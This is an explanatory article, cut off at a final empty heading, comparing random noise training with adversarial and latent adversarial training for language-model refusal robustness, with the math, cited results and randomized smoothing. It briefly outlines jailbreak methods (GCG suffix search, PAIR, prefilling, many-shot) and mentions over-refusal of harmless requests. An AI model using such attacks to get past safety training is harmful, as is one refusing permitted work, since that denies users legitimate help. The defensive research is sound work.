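# When random noise training matches adversarial training for language model safety

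## Adversarial training, noise training and the control that separates them

Adversarial training and noise training are two ways to keep a neural network's behavior steady when something disturbs its input or internal calculations. In both, developers apply a perturbation, which is a change to the numbers the network processes, and train the network to give the output they would have wanted without it. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful perturbation within a size limit, while noise training draws one at random. Noise training is the older method, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces it back to 1992. Noise training takes almost no more compute than ordinary training. Adversarial training took its present form in the 2010s in work on image classifiers, and researchers now also use it to make language models harder to manipulate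 into dangerous answers. Nearly all of the extra compute it requires goes to the search, so it matters how much of the resulting robustness comes from the search, how much would have come from any perturbation of similar size, and how much comes from the training examples alone.

### Refusal training and the attacks on it

The simplest way to stop a language model from answering dangerous requests is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on harmful requests paired with refusals, without any perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version whose loss has two terms. A "toward" term makes the refusal more probable, and an "away" term makes a harmful answer to the same request less probable. Developers usually mix in ordinary conversations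 as well. Without them, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues), training can produce a model that gives every prompt the same generic refusal. This is an extreme case of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer out of a model despite this training. Four kinds of attack recur in the experiments on these defences:

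- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that, placed after the request, makes compliance likely.
- PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) has a second language model reword the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue from there.
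- Many-shot jailbreaking, the subject of *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fills a long prompt with hundreds of demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour.

The usual yardstick is attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge marks as having produced the harmful behaviour. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Where an attack gets several tries at each request, researchers often count requests instead of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this as

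$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some } t\le K\,\big],$$

where $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, $K$ is the number of tries, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge sees a success.

Both $K$ and $J$ can change the figure a lot. An attack that works once in a hundred independent tries succeeds on about 60% of requests if it gets 90 tries at each. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and had the answers translated back. This attack scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 selected responses had only translated the request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues,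 2026) likens careless comparison of such rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other.

### The two objectives and the price of one training step

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $x$ for a harmful request in numerical form, $y$ for the refusal, and $\ell$ for the loss, which is high when the model gives the refusal a low probability. Refusal training, in its simplest form, minimizes the average loss on undisturbed requests:

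$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

Noise training adds a perturbation $\delta$, drawn from a fixed random distribution $r$, and averages over the draws:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum over every perturbation whose size is at most the budget $\epsilon$:

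$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max problem central to the field. It is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can do much damage there. A low average loss does not guarantee this, because a few perturbations can still cause a very high loss. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, show that the two objectives are the ends of one scale. Their general objective raises the loss to a power $q$, averages it over the perturbations and takes the $q$-th root. It equals the noise objective at $q=1$ and approaches the worst case as $q$ grows without limit. They also observe that random Gaussian samples "are rarely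 good adversarial examples", which is the main reason to expect the two kinds of training to produce different results.

The average is easy to estimate with a single draw. The maximum has no formula, so adversarial training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose the budget is a limit on L2 length, the ordinary straight-line length of a vector. The search starts from a small or zero $\delta$. A forward pass runs the model on $x+\delta$ and gives the loss; a backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of that loss with respect to $\delta$, with the weights held still. The search then takes a step of size $\alpha$ uphill,

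$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection: a $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$ shrinks back to length $\epsilon$, and a shorter one stays as it is. After $K$ such steps the search stops. One more forward and backward pass, with $\delta$ now fixed, gives the gradient for the weights, and the weights move downhill. That makes $K+1$ forward and $K+1$ backward passes for one update.

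PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. So at least for small image networks, PGD seems to reach about the highest loss that a gradient-based search can find.

A noise training step is much shorter. The program draws $\delta$, rescales it if necessary, and runs one forward and one backward pass to update the weights. A Gaussian draw with standard deviation $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so matching an adversarial budget of 6.0 in a vector of 4,096 numbers requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.09. Each number then changes only slightly, in a random direction.

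Xhonneux and colleagues use ten search steps, so their adversarial training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes per weight update, where noise training needs one of each. Some recipes make several updates after each search. One in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) runs 16 PGD steps and then makes four weight updates. If those four updates share the same perturbation, the ratio falls to five to one. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes over whole training runs and report that their adversarial methods need nine times as many as plain refusal training.

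### Where a perturbation can enter

These figures apply only when the perturbation is a vector. R2D2, a defence that trains against GCG suffixes made of real tokens, required 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training by the same count. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the number of passes needed for each adversarial example. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, while a search over vectors needs 10 of each.

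Tokens are entries in a list, so an attack can't adjust them gradually by following a gradient. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a number, but there is nothing halfway between token 67 and token 68. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) states that "tokenization is not differentiable". The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of thousands of numbers, and gradients exist from there onwards. But a step along the gradient almost always lands on a vector that belongs to no token. Attacks such as GCG therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements, then run the model on many of them to see which one works. They can't try every suffix, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of twenty tokens.

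Random perturbation has no such difficulty with text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a defence that randomly changes a chosen percentage of a prompt's characters when the model is in use. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the characters unchanged and vary how the text is split into tokens. Training on randomly sampled splits made their models more robust to random and adversarial changes in tokenisation.

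Noise and search become directly comparable at the embeddings, because both add a vector. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds Gaussian noise, $e+z$ with $z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$, to each embedding $e$ while the model is answering; Xhonneux and colleagues search for the added vector during training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb it at four layers, each with its own L2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. Casper and colleagues argue for perturbing deeper in the network because later representations are more abstract, so a small perturbation there may cause a failure that would be hard to trigger from the input. Finally, a perturbation to the weights can stand in for the changes that someone else's fine-tuning would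 make.

### Three arms and two differences

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the model it started from doesn't separate the effects of adding refusal examples, adding perturbations, and choosing those perturbations adversarially. Refusal examples alone can account for much of the difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct plain refusal training, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 3.9% and that of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 13.5%, although that of PAIR attacks rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

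Separating the causes takes three training runs, or arms, with the same data and starting model. One uses no perturbation, one uses random noise, and one uses searched perturbations. Subtracting the no-perturbation result from the random-noise result gives the effect of generic disturbance, and subtracting the random-noise result from the searched-perturbation result gives the effect of worst-case optimization. The numbers below are invented attack success rates from two imaginary experiments.

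| Arm or difference | Invented experiment A | Invented experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation (refusal training) | 40% | 40% |
| Random noise | 22% | 38% |
| Searched perturbation | 18% | 18% |
| Noise minus none | −18 points | −2 points |
| Searched minus noise | −4 points | −20 points |

Adversarial training lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 18% in both experiments, so they look identical without the noise-training arm. That arm shows that most of the gain in A comes from disturbance of any kind, while nearly all of the gain in B comes from the search. If each arm in A had been tested on a separate set of only 100 requests, the standard error of the four-point gap would be about six points, too large to distinguish noise training from adversarial training.

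The middle arm is the noise control, which published comparisons often lack. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared refusal training without perturbation against several kinds of LAT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, holding all else constant. The unperturbed arm reached the lowest training loss, and did so fastest, but was the most vulnerable to jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the perturbations helped, but no arm used random perturbations, so it is unknown how much those would have helped. Chen and colleagues did find that their perturbation directions rarely caused jailbreaks while still random and often did after optimization. But a weak attack may still be useful to train on, and testing that requires a training run with random perturbations.

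Casper and colleagues included the control by training one arm under random latent perturbations with the same norm as those found by search. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies the same idea to testing. For each token that a gradient-guided attack replaces, it puts a randomly chosen token at the same position in a paired copy, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of token. Matching by size is debatable, though, because a random vector does less harm than one of the same length found by search. A defender of noise training can fairly ask for a test with a larger $\sigma$ before conceding that search is needed.

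Whether noise training matches adversarial training also depends on what the experimenter measures. Robey and colleagues ran all three arms on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by at most 8/255. The accuracies for each arm were as follows:

| Training | Clean images | Randomly perturbed images | Images perturbed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
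| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| Searched perturbation (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Noise training does better than adversarial training by ten points on clean images and by seven on randomly perturbed images. It does 46 points worse against the perturbation that adversarial training targets, which is no better than using neither method. For a language model, clean quality means keeping general ability and also avoiding over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones in its training data.

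Resistance to new jailbreaks is a separate measure from resistance to the perturbations used in training, and it is usually the one developers care about. A chat user cannot add a vector to the residual stream, and Casper and colleagues say they do not aim to resist an attacker who can. They use latent perturbations to prepare the model for unforeseen failures. A large lead on the perturbations used in training could disappear or even reverse on new attacks. In their experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adversarial training on the input left most saved versions of the classifier less robust to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack than the classifier was before that training.

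## What random noise and worst-case perturbations each penalise

Robey and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier was no more robust to PGD attacks than one trained on clean images. We can explain much of this result by approximating the loss near one input with its slope and curvature, then calculating how much random noise and worst-case perturbations each raise it. The same calculation shows when training on noise should work as well as searching for worst-case perturbations.

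### The loss near one input

Hold the weights and the refusal fixed and treat the loss as a function of $x$ alone, where $x$ can be a set of embeddings or hidden activations as easily as an image. For a small perturbation, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+O(\|\delta\|^3).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction, and $H$ is the Hessian, the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature.

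Take noise first, and let $\delta$ have length $\epsilon$ and a random direction. Every direction is as likely as its opposite, so the slope term averages to zero. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to $\epsilon^2$ and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $\epsilon^2/d$, while the product of two different coordinates averages zero. Only the diagonal of $H$ survives, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

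$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big]-\ell(x)\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives the same result for Gaussian noise on a network's input, written as $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. The two forms agree because Gaussian noise of typical length $\epsilon$ has $\sigma^2=\epsilon^2/d$.

The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points, to a first approximation, straight along the gradient. Putting $\delta=\epsilon g/\|g\|$ into the expansion gives

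$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\approx\epsilon\,\|g\|+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{g^{\top}Hg}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The first term is the slope and the second is the curvature in the steepest direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) gives both expansions for perturbations to a network's weights, and the same algebra applies to inputs and activations.

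Adversarial training mainly penalises steepness, and noise training penalises average curvature. Halving the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ halves the leading adversarial term but cuts the noise term to a quarter, so the noise penalty becomes weaker relative to the adversarial one as the budget shrinks.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain the difference coordinate by coordinate. An adversarial perturbation sets the sign and size of each coordinate to suit the gradient, so thousands of tiny increases in the loss add up. Under random noise, about half of the coordinates decrease the loss instead, so the changes mostly cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also show that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples with an L2 budget adds $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|$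 to the ordinary loss. If each coordinate is limited separately, the sum of the gradient's absolute values replaces its length $\|g\|$.

Random noise also penalises the gradient to some extent. A language model's loss on a refusal is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the refusal's probability. Differentiating twice gives $H=gg^{\top}-\nabla^2p/p$, where $\nabla^2p$ is the Hessian of $p$. The trace of $gg^{\top}$ is $\|g\|^2$, so noise penalises the square of the gradient's norm, with a factor of $1/d$. *Invariant backpropagation* works through the simplest case, a single linear neuron, where the trace of $H$ equals $\|g\|^2$ exactly.

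### The square-root-of-dimension gap

The slope term averages to zero over random draws, but any single draw still moves the loss up or down a little. The usual way to compare a random direction with the worst one is by the typical size of this change. A random unit vector has a typical component of $1/\sqrt d$ along any fixed direction, so a random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ typically changes the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt d$, compared with $\epsilon\|g\|$ for the worst case.

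Many language models represent each token by a vector of 4,096 numbers, so noise on one token has 1/64 (one over the square root of 4,096) of the first-order effect of a worst-case perturbation of equal length. A perturbation of a 50-token prompt has 204,800 coordinates, and the fraction falls to about 1/450. This assumes a single limit on the length of the whole perturbation. If each token has its own limit, the fraction is still about 1/450 when the tokens matter equally, but it is 1/64 when the loss depends on only one of them.

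Drawing more samples does little to close the gap. The components of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64, and the largest of a million draws from a bell curve is a little under five standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million random perturbations would have about 8% of the effect of one gradient step.

Suppose $d=4096$ and $\epsilon=1$, and the loss has a gradient of length 0.5, a curvature of 0.4 along that gradient and a Hessian trace of 40. The worst perturbation raises the loss by $0.5+0.2=0.7$. Noise raises it by $40/8192$ on average, or about 0.005. The gradient also moves the loss up or down by about 0.008 on each noise draw, which is more than the average penalty.

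A training run that uses one draw per example therefore receives the curvature penalty plus a larger random fluctuation. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023), which studies noise on weights, hypothesises that this randomness explains some of the disappointing results for noise injection, and that penalising the trace may be effective after all. To reduce this randomness, it averages the loss at $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, which cancels the slope term exactly and leaves the curvature, but requires a second forward and backward pass.

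### Bishop's equivalence

The idea that noise acts as a penalty on the trained function is much older than adversarial training. Bishop (1995) proved a precise version in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularization adds a term to the loss that penalises the squared derivatives of the function being fitted, so it favours the smoother of two functions that fit the data equally well.

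Bishop considered a network with outputs $f_k(x)$ and targets $t_k$, trained on squared error, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each input. Expanding the error gives two extra terms. One contains squared first derivatives of the outputs. The other multiplies each error $f_k-t_k$ by a second derivative and can be negative, which makes it awkward to minimize directly. Bishop's contribution was to show that the awkward term drops out at the minimum. The function that minimizes squared error is the average target for each input, so the errors there average to zero, and adding noise shifts the minimum only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. What remains is

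$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Training with noise and training on clean inputs with this penalty then lead to the same network.

The proof assumes that the noise is small, has zero mean and equal variance in every coordinate, and is uncorrelated between coordinates. It also assumes that the data set is large enough to approximate the true distribution, that the network is flexible enough to represent the average target, and that training reaches the minimum. Refusal training meets several of these conditions poorly, because developers fine-tune on a limited set of requests and stop well before convergence.

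The language-model loss is also different, since it belongs to the cross-entropy family. For cross-entropy, Bishop found a similar penalty in which each squared derivative has the weight $1/\big(f_k(1-f_k)\big)$. This is not a standard Tikhonov penalty. The weight is 4 when the output $f_k$ is 0.5 and about 101 when it is 0.99, so the same sensitivity is penalised far more where the network is nearly certain.

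*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the penalty that results from adding noise inside a network. It finds that the penalty falls on functions that vary rapidly, and most heavily on layers close to the output, so noise of one fixed size does not smooth every layer equally.

### When the gradient is zero

A loss of the form $-\ln p$ cannot fall below zero. When a model already refuses a request with near-certainty, its loss is close to zero, and a smooth loss is nearly flat there. The slope term is then nearly zero for both methods, so the comparison depends on curvature.

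When the gradient $g$ is zero, the worst perturbation points along the direction of greatest curvature and adds $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1$ to the loss, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Noise still adds $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$. The trace is the sum of all $d$ eigenvalues, so noise penalises the average curvature, while adversarial training penalises the largest.

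Suppose that $k$ directions are equally sensitive, each with curvature $\lambda$, and that the loss is flat in all the others. The trace is then $k\lambda$, and the noise penalty is $k/d$ times the worst-case one. Both grow with the square of the length, so noise needs a norm larger by $\sqrt{d/k}$ to have the same effect. For $d=4096$ this gives:

| Equally sensitive directions ($k$) | Noise penalty as a share of the worst case | Extra length noise needs |
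|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4,096 | 64 times |
| 41 | about 1/100 | about 10 times |
| 1,024 | 1/4 | 2 times |
| 4,096 | 1 | none |

The two penalties are equal in the last row because the loss rises equally fast in every direction, so searching for a worst direction makes no difference. In a real network, the eigenvalues of $H$ differ, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)/\lambda_1$ replaces $k$.

The number of outputs limits how evenly a network's sensitivity can spread across input directions. When the network fits its targets exactly under squared error, the Hessian is $J^{\top}J$, where $J$ is the table of first derivatives in Bishop's penalty, and it can't have more curved directions than the network has outputs. A classifier with ten outputs and CIFAR-10's 3,072 input numbers has at most ten curved directions, so noise must be at least 17 times longer than a worst-case perturbation to raise the loss by the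 same amount on average. A language model produces a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every token of a refusal, so this limit is far looser, and how evenly the model's sensitivity spreads has to be measured.

Penalties on the divergence between a model's output distributions for an input and a perturbed copy always fall under the zero-gradient case. The divergence is zero when the input is unchanged and can never be negative, so its gradient at that point is exactly zero. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that perturbs the input randomly and another, virtual adversarial training, that perturbs it in the direction where the output changes most. The table above gives the ratio between the random and searched versions. According to the same paper, regularization of this kind usually takes less compute than adversarial training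 but can protect less well against targeted attacks.

### Early tests on image classifiers

The first well-known noise control, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), predates PGD training and language-model jailbreaks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes in well-chosen directions add up. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full 0.25 in whichever direction raises the loss.

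For the controls they trained similar networks with random noise in place of the attack. One version added or subtracted 0.25 at random for each pixel. The other drew each change uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. They then attacked all the networks with FGSM:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +0.25 or −0.25 per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
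| Uniform noise from −0.25 to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise left the error rate within about three points of where it started, while adversarial training cut it by more than 70. The first control is clean because a random pattern of plus and minus 0.25 has the same L2 length as an FGSM perturbation, 7, and differs only in its signs. A random pattern matches the gradient's signs at about 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take 14, so its increases and decreases in the loss almost cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about zero-mean noise in general and added that it often lowers the loss, which makes the example easier. They described adversarial training as a way of picking out the hard examples from among the noisy ones.

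The experiment tested the adversarially trained network against the same one-step attack used in its training, which is a weak test by later standards. The 17.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to the network's error under a stronger search. The finding about the noise-trained networks still holds, because they failed even against this weak attack.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measured how far an image has to move before a network with no special training changes its answer. For a linear classifier with $d$-dimensional inputs, the paper proved that the distance in a random direction is, with high probability, about $\sqrt d$ times the distance in the worst direction. The same holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between the two classes is nearly flat. On ImageNet photographs the factor is about 400, which is why a classifier can tolerate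 visible noise and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

They also studied a mixture of random and worst-case perturbations, in which they searched for the worst perturbation within $m$ randomly chosen directions. The factor then becomes $\sqrt{d/m}$, so searching just 1% of the directions recovers much of the worst case, with a perturbation only ten times longer than an unrestricted search needs. Across four networks and three data sets, with 1,000 images for each network, the measured distances were within 10% of this prediction on average, for subspaces ranging from the full space down to one hundredth of it.

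The theorem for nonlinear classifiers holds only if the curvature of the boundary stays below a tight limit proportional to $m/d$, which is strictest for purely random noise, where $m=1$. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. They took the accuracy of their predictions as further evidence that the curvature was low, but did not measure it directly in high dimensions.

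### Conditions for a match

Noise training could match adversarial training if the noise were much larger. Fawzi and colleagues' result roughly indicates how large. If the boundary is flat, resisting a worst-case perturbation of length $\epsilon$ means resisting random noise of length about $\epsilon\sqrt d$, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about $\epsilon$ per coordinate. (Randomized smoothing uses a related fact to give a provable guarantee.) For perturbations of length up to 6.0 on a vector of 4,096 numbers, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 6, whereas noise of the same length as the perturbation has a standard deviation of only 0.09. Whether any useful signal survives the larger noise depends on how large the activations are.

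Larger noise raises the average loss only through curvature, since noise of any length would leave the average unchanged if the loss were exactly linear. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) perturbed the weights of ResNet-18, a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Random noise had to be about 100 times as long as a gradient-based perturbation to raise the training loss equally. The network has roughly 11 million weights, so the factor would have been more than 3,000 if the loss were sensitive in only one direction. Taken at face value, a factor of 100 corresponds to about 1,100 equally sensitive directions, though the noise was scaled separately for each filter and the perturbations were large enough to make the formula unreliable.

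Such large noise makes training harder. Li and colleagues derive a bound on the size of the gradient during training that contains a term proportional to $\sigma^2d$, which doesn't shrink with more training. They addressed this by mixing the noisy loss with the ordinary one, which allowed still larger noise. On ImageNet, the gradient-based method reached 77.15% accuracy, plain noise 76.77%, and the mixture 77.82%. Noise can therefore outperform the gradient-based method when its size is tuned and training is stabilized. However, these results measure accuracy on ordinary test images, where averaging over small disturbances may be enough. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) found only a marginal gain from random weight perturbations in its comparison on CIFAR images, which did not use the mixture.

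Random noise training can also match adversarial training without extra noise when sensitivity is spread evenly. Wen and colleagues found a partial example in weight space. They analysed sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes one gradient step uphill in the weights before each update. SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian when computed on the whole data set, but when computed on one example at a time it reduces the trace, which noise also penalises. This happens because, in their setting, each example's loss curves in only one direction at the minimum, so its largest eigenvalue is also its trace, and the traces of different examples add up. One-example SAM and random noise then prefer the same solutions, but the noise penalty is still weaker by a factor of $d$ for perturbations of equal length.

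The remaining possibility is that the search for a worst-case perturbation fails, and it would have to fail badly. Suppose that PGD starts from zero and takes ten steps of $\epsilon/100$. It can travel at most a tenth of its budget, but if it follows the gradient, its first-order effect in 4,096 dimensions is still about six times that of full-length noise. A search does as poorly as noise only if it has almost no useful information about direction, for instance because it follows the gradient of the wrong objective, or because the model's gradients are uninformative even though the model is still vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier work that broke defences of the latter type by approximating the missing gradients. When an experiment finds that adversarial training does no better than noise, a broken search is therefore one of the first things to rule out.

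### Where the local picture breaks down

All of this relies on an expansion that is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at realistic sizes, although in their experiments the first-order prediction closely matched the measured damage. However, many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear only inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines through the input space of image classifiers and found that the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. The expansion is therefore likely to fail sooner along the direction that adversarial training uses than along a random one. The result also contradicts the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples come from networks being too linear,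 but it doesn't affect the results of their noise control.

Noise can be analysed without the expansion. In *Noise Injection*, Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997) used the assumption that the function is smooth everywhere to bound how often a random perturbation raises the loss far above its average. They suggested combining noise with a direct penalty on roughness.

A network can also reduce a penalty without becoming usefully less sensitive. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers and found that, in networks with unbounded activations, the activations grew so large that a perturbation of fixed size became negligible by comparison. The same can happen with random noise, so the length of a perturbation means little without the size of the activations it disturbs.

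The penalties also describe the loss on the training examples, while robustness matters on new ones. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to withstand the random noise that analog hardware introduces into their weights. For weak test noise, SAM's gradient-chosen perturbations did better than random noise of any strength they tried, even though training on the test noise directly minimizes the average training loss under that noise. On one data set, SAM had a higher training loss under noise than all but one of the noise-trained networks, yet it had the best accuracy on new images under noise.

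SAM did poorly against strong test noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients: a large perturbation can move the network to a place where the loss is almost flat, so the gradients there give training little direction. Random noise had the same problem to a lesser degree, and gradually increasing the perturbation's strength during training helped both methods. They also found that the best training noise was stronger than the test noise, which is another reason to test a noise control at several strengths. At the highest test level, accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set was 47.1% without noise training, 59.4% with training noise of the same strength as the test noise, and 61.4% with somewhat stronger training noise, although accuracy varied by almost three points between draws of test noise.

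## Randomized smoothing and its versions for text

Noise training prepares a network to handle random perturbations on average, but by itself it does little against a worst-case perturbation. Randomized smoothing strengthens the defense by also adding noise when the network is in use. The defender runs the network on many randomly perturbed copies of an input and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of these copies, so even a carefully chosen change can affect only a small share of the answers.

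### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into an exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Call the trained network the base classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of $x$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+z)=c\big),\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

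Suppose that $f$ gives the winning class to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and that $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer under every perturbation whose L2 length is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 90% of the votes, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. With 99% of the votes it is 1.16. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255.

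The proof finds the worst case for a perturbation $\delta$, which moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The defender knows only that the base classifier $f$ gave the winning class to a share $p$ of the original cloud. Among all classifiers with that share, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The winning class's share after the move is then $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Fawzi and colleagues had to assume a nearly flat boundary to relate random perturbations to worst-case ones, but this guarantee needs no assumption about the network because the flat boundary is the worst case.

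The noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 194, which is about 300 times the radius of 0.64.

The theorem holds however $f$ was trained, but the radius is only useful if $f$ classifies noisy images correctly. A network trained only on clean images often doesn't, because in high dimensions noisy images are unlike anything in its training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ as the vote. This training produces the high vote share, and the vote turns that share into a worst-case guarantee. A single prediction from the trained network, without the vote, has no certified radius.

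They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifiers behind those three figures scored 67%, 57% and 44% on unperturbed images.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on $p$ is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

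### What search adds on top of noise

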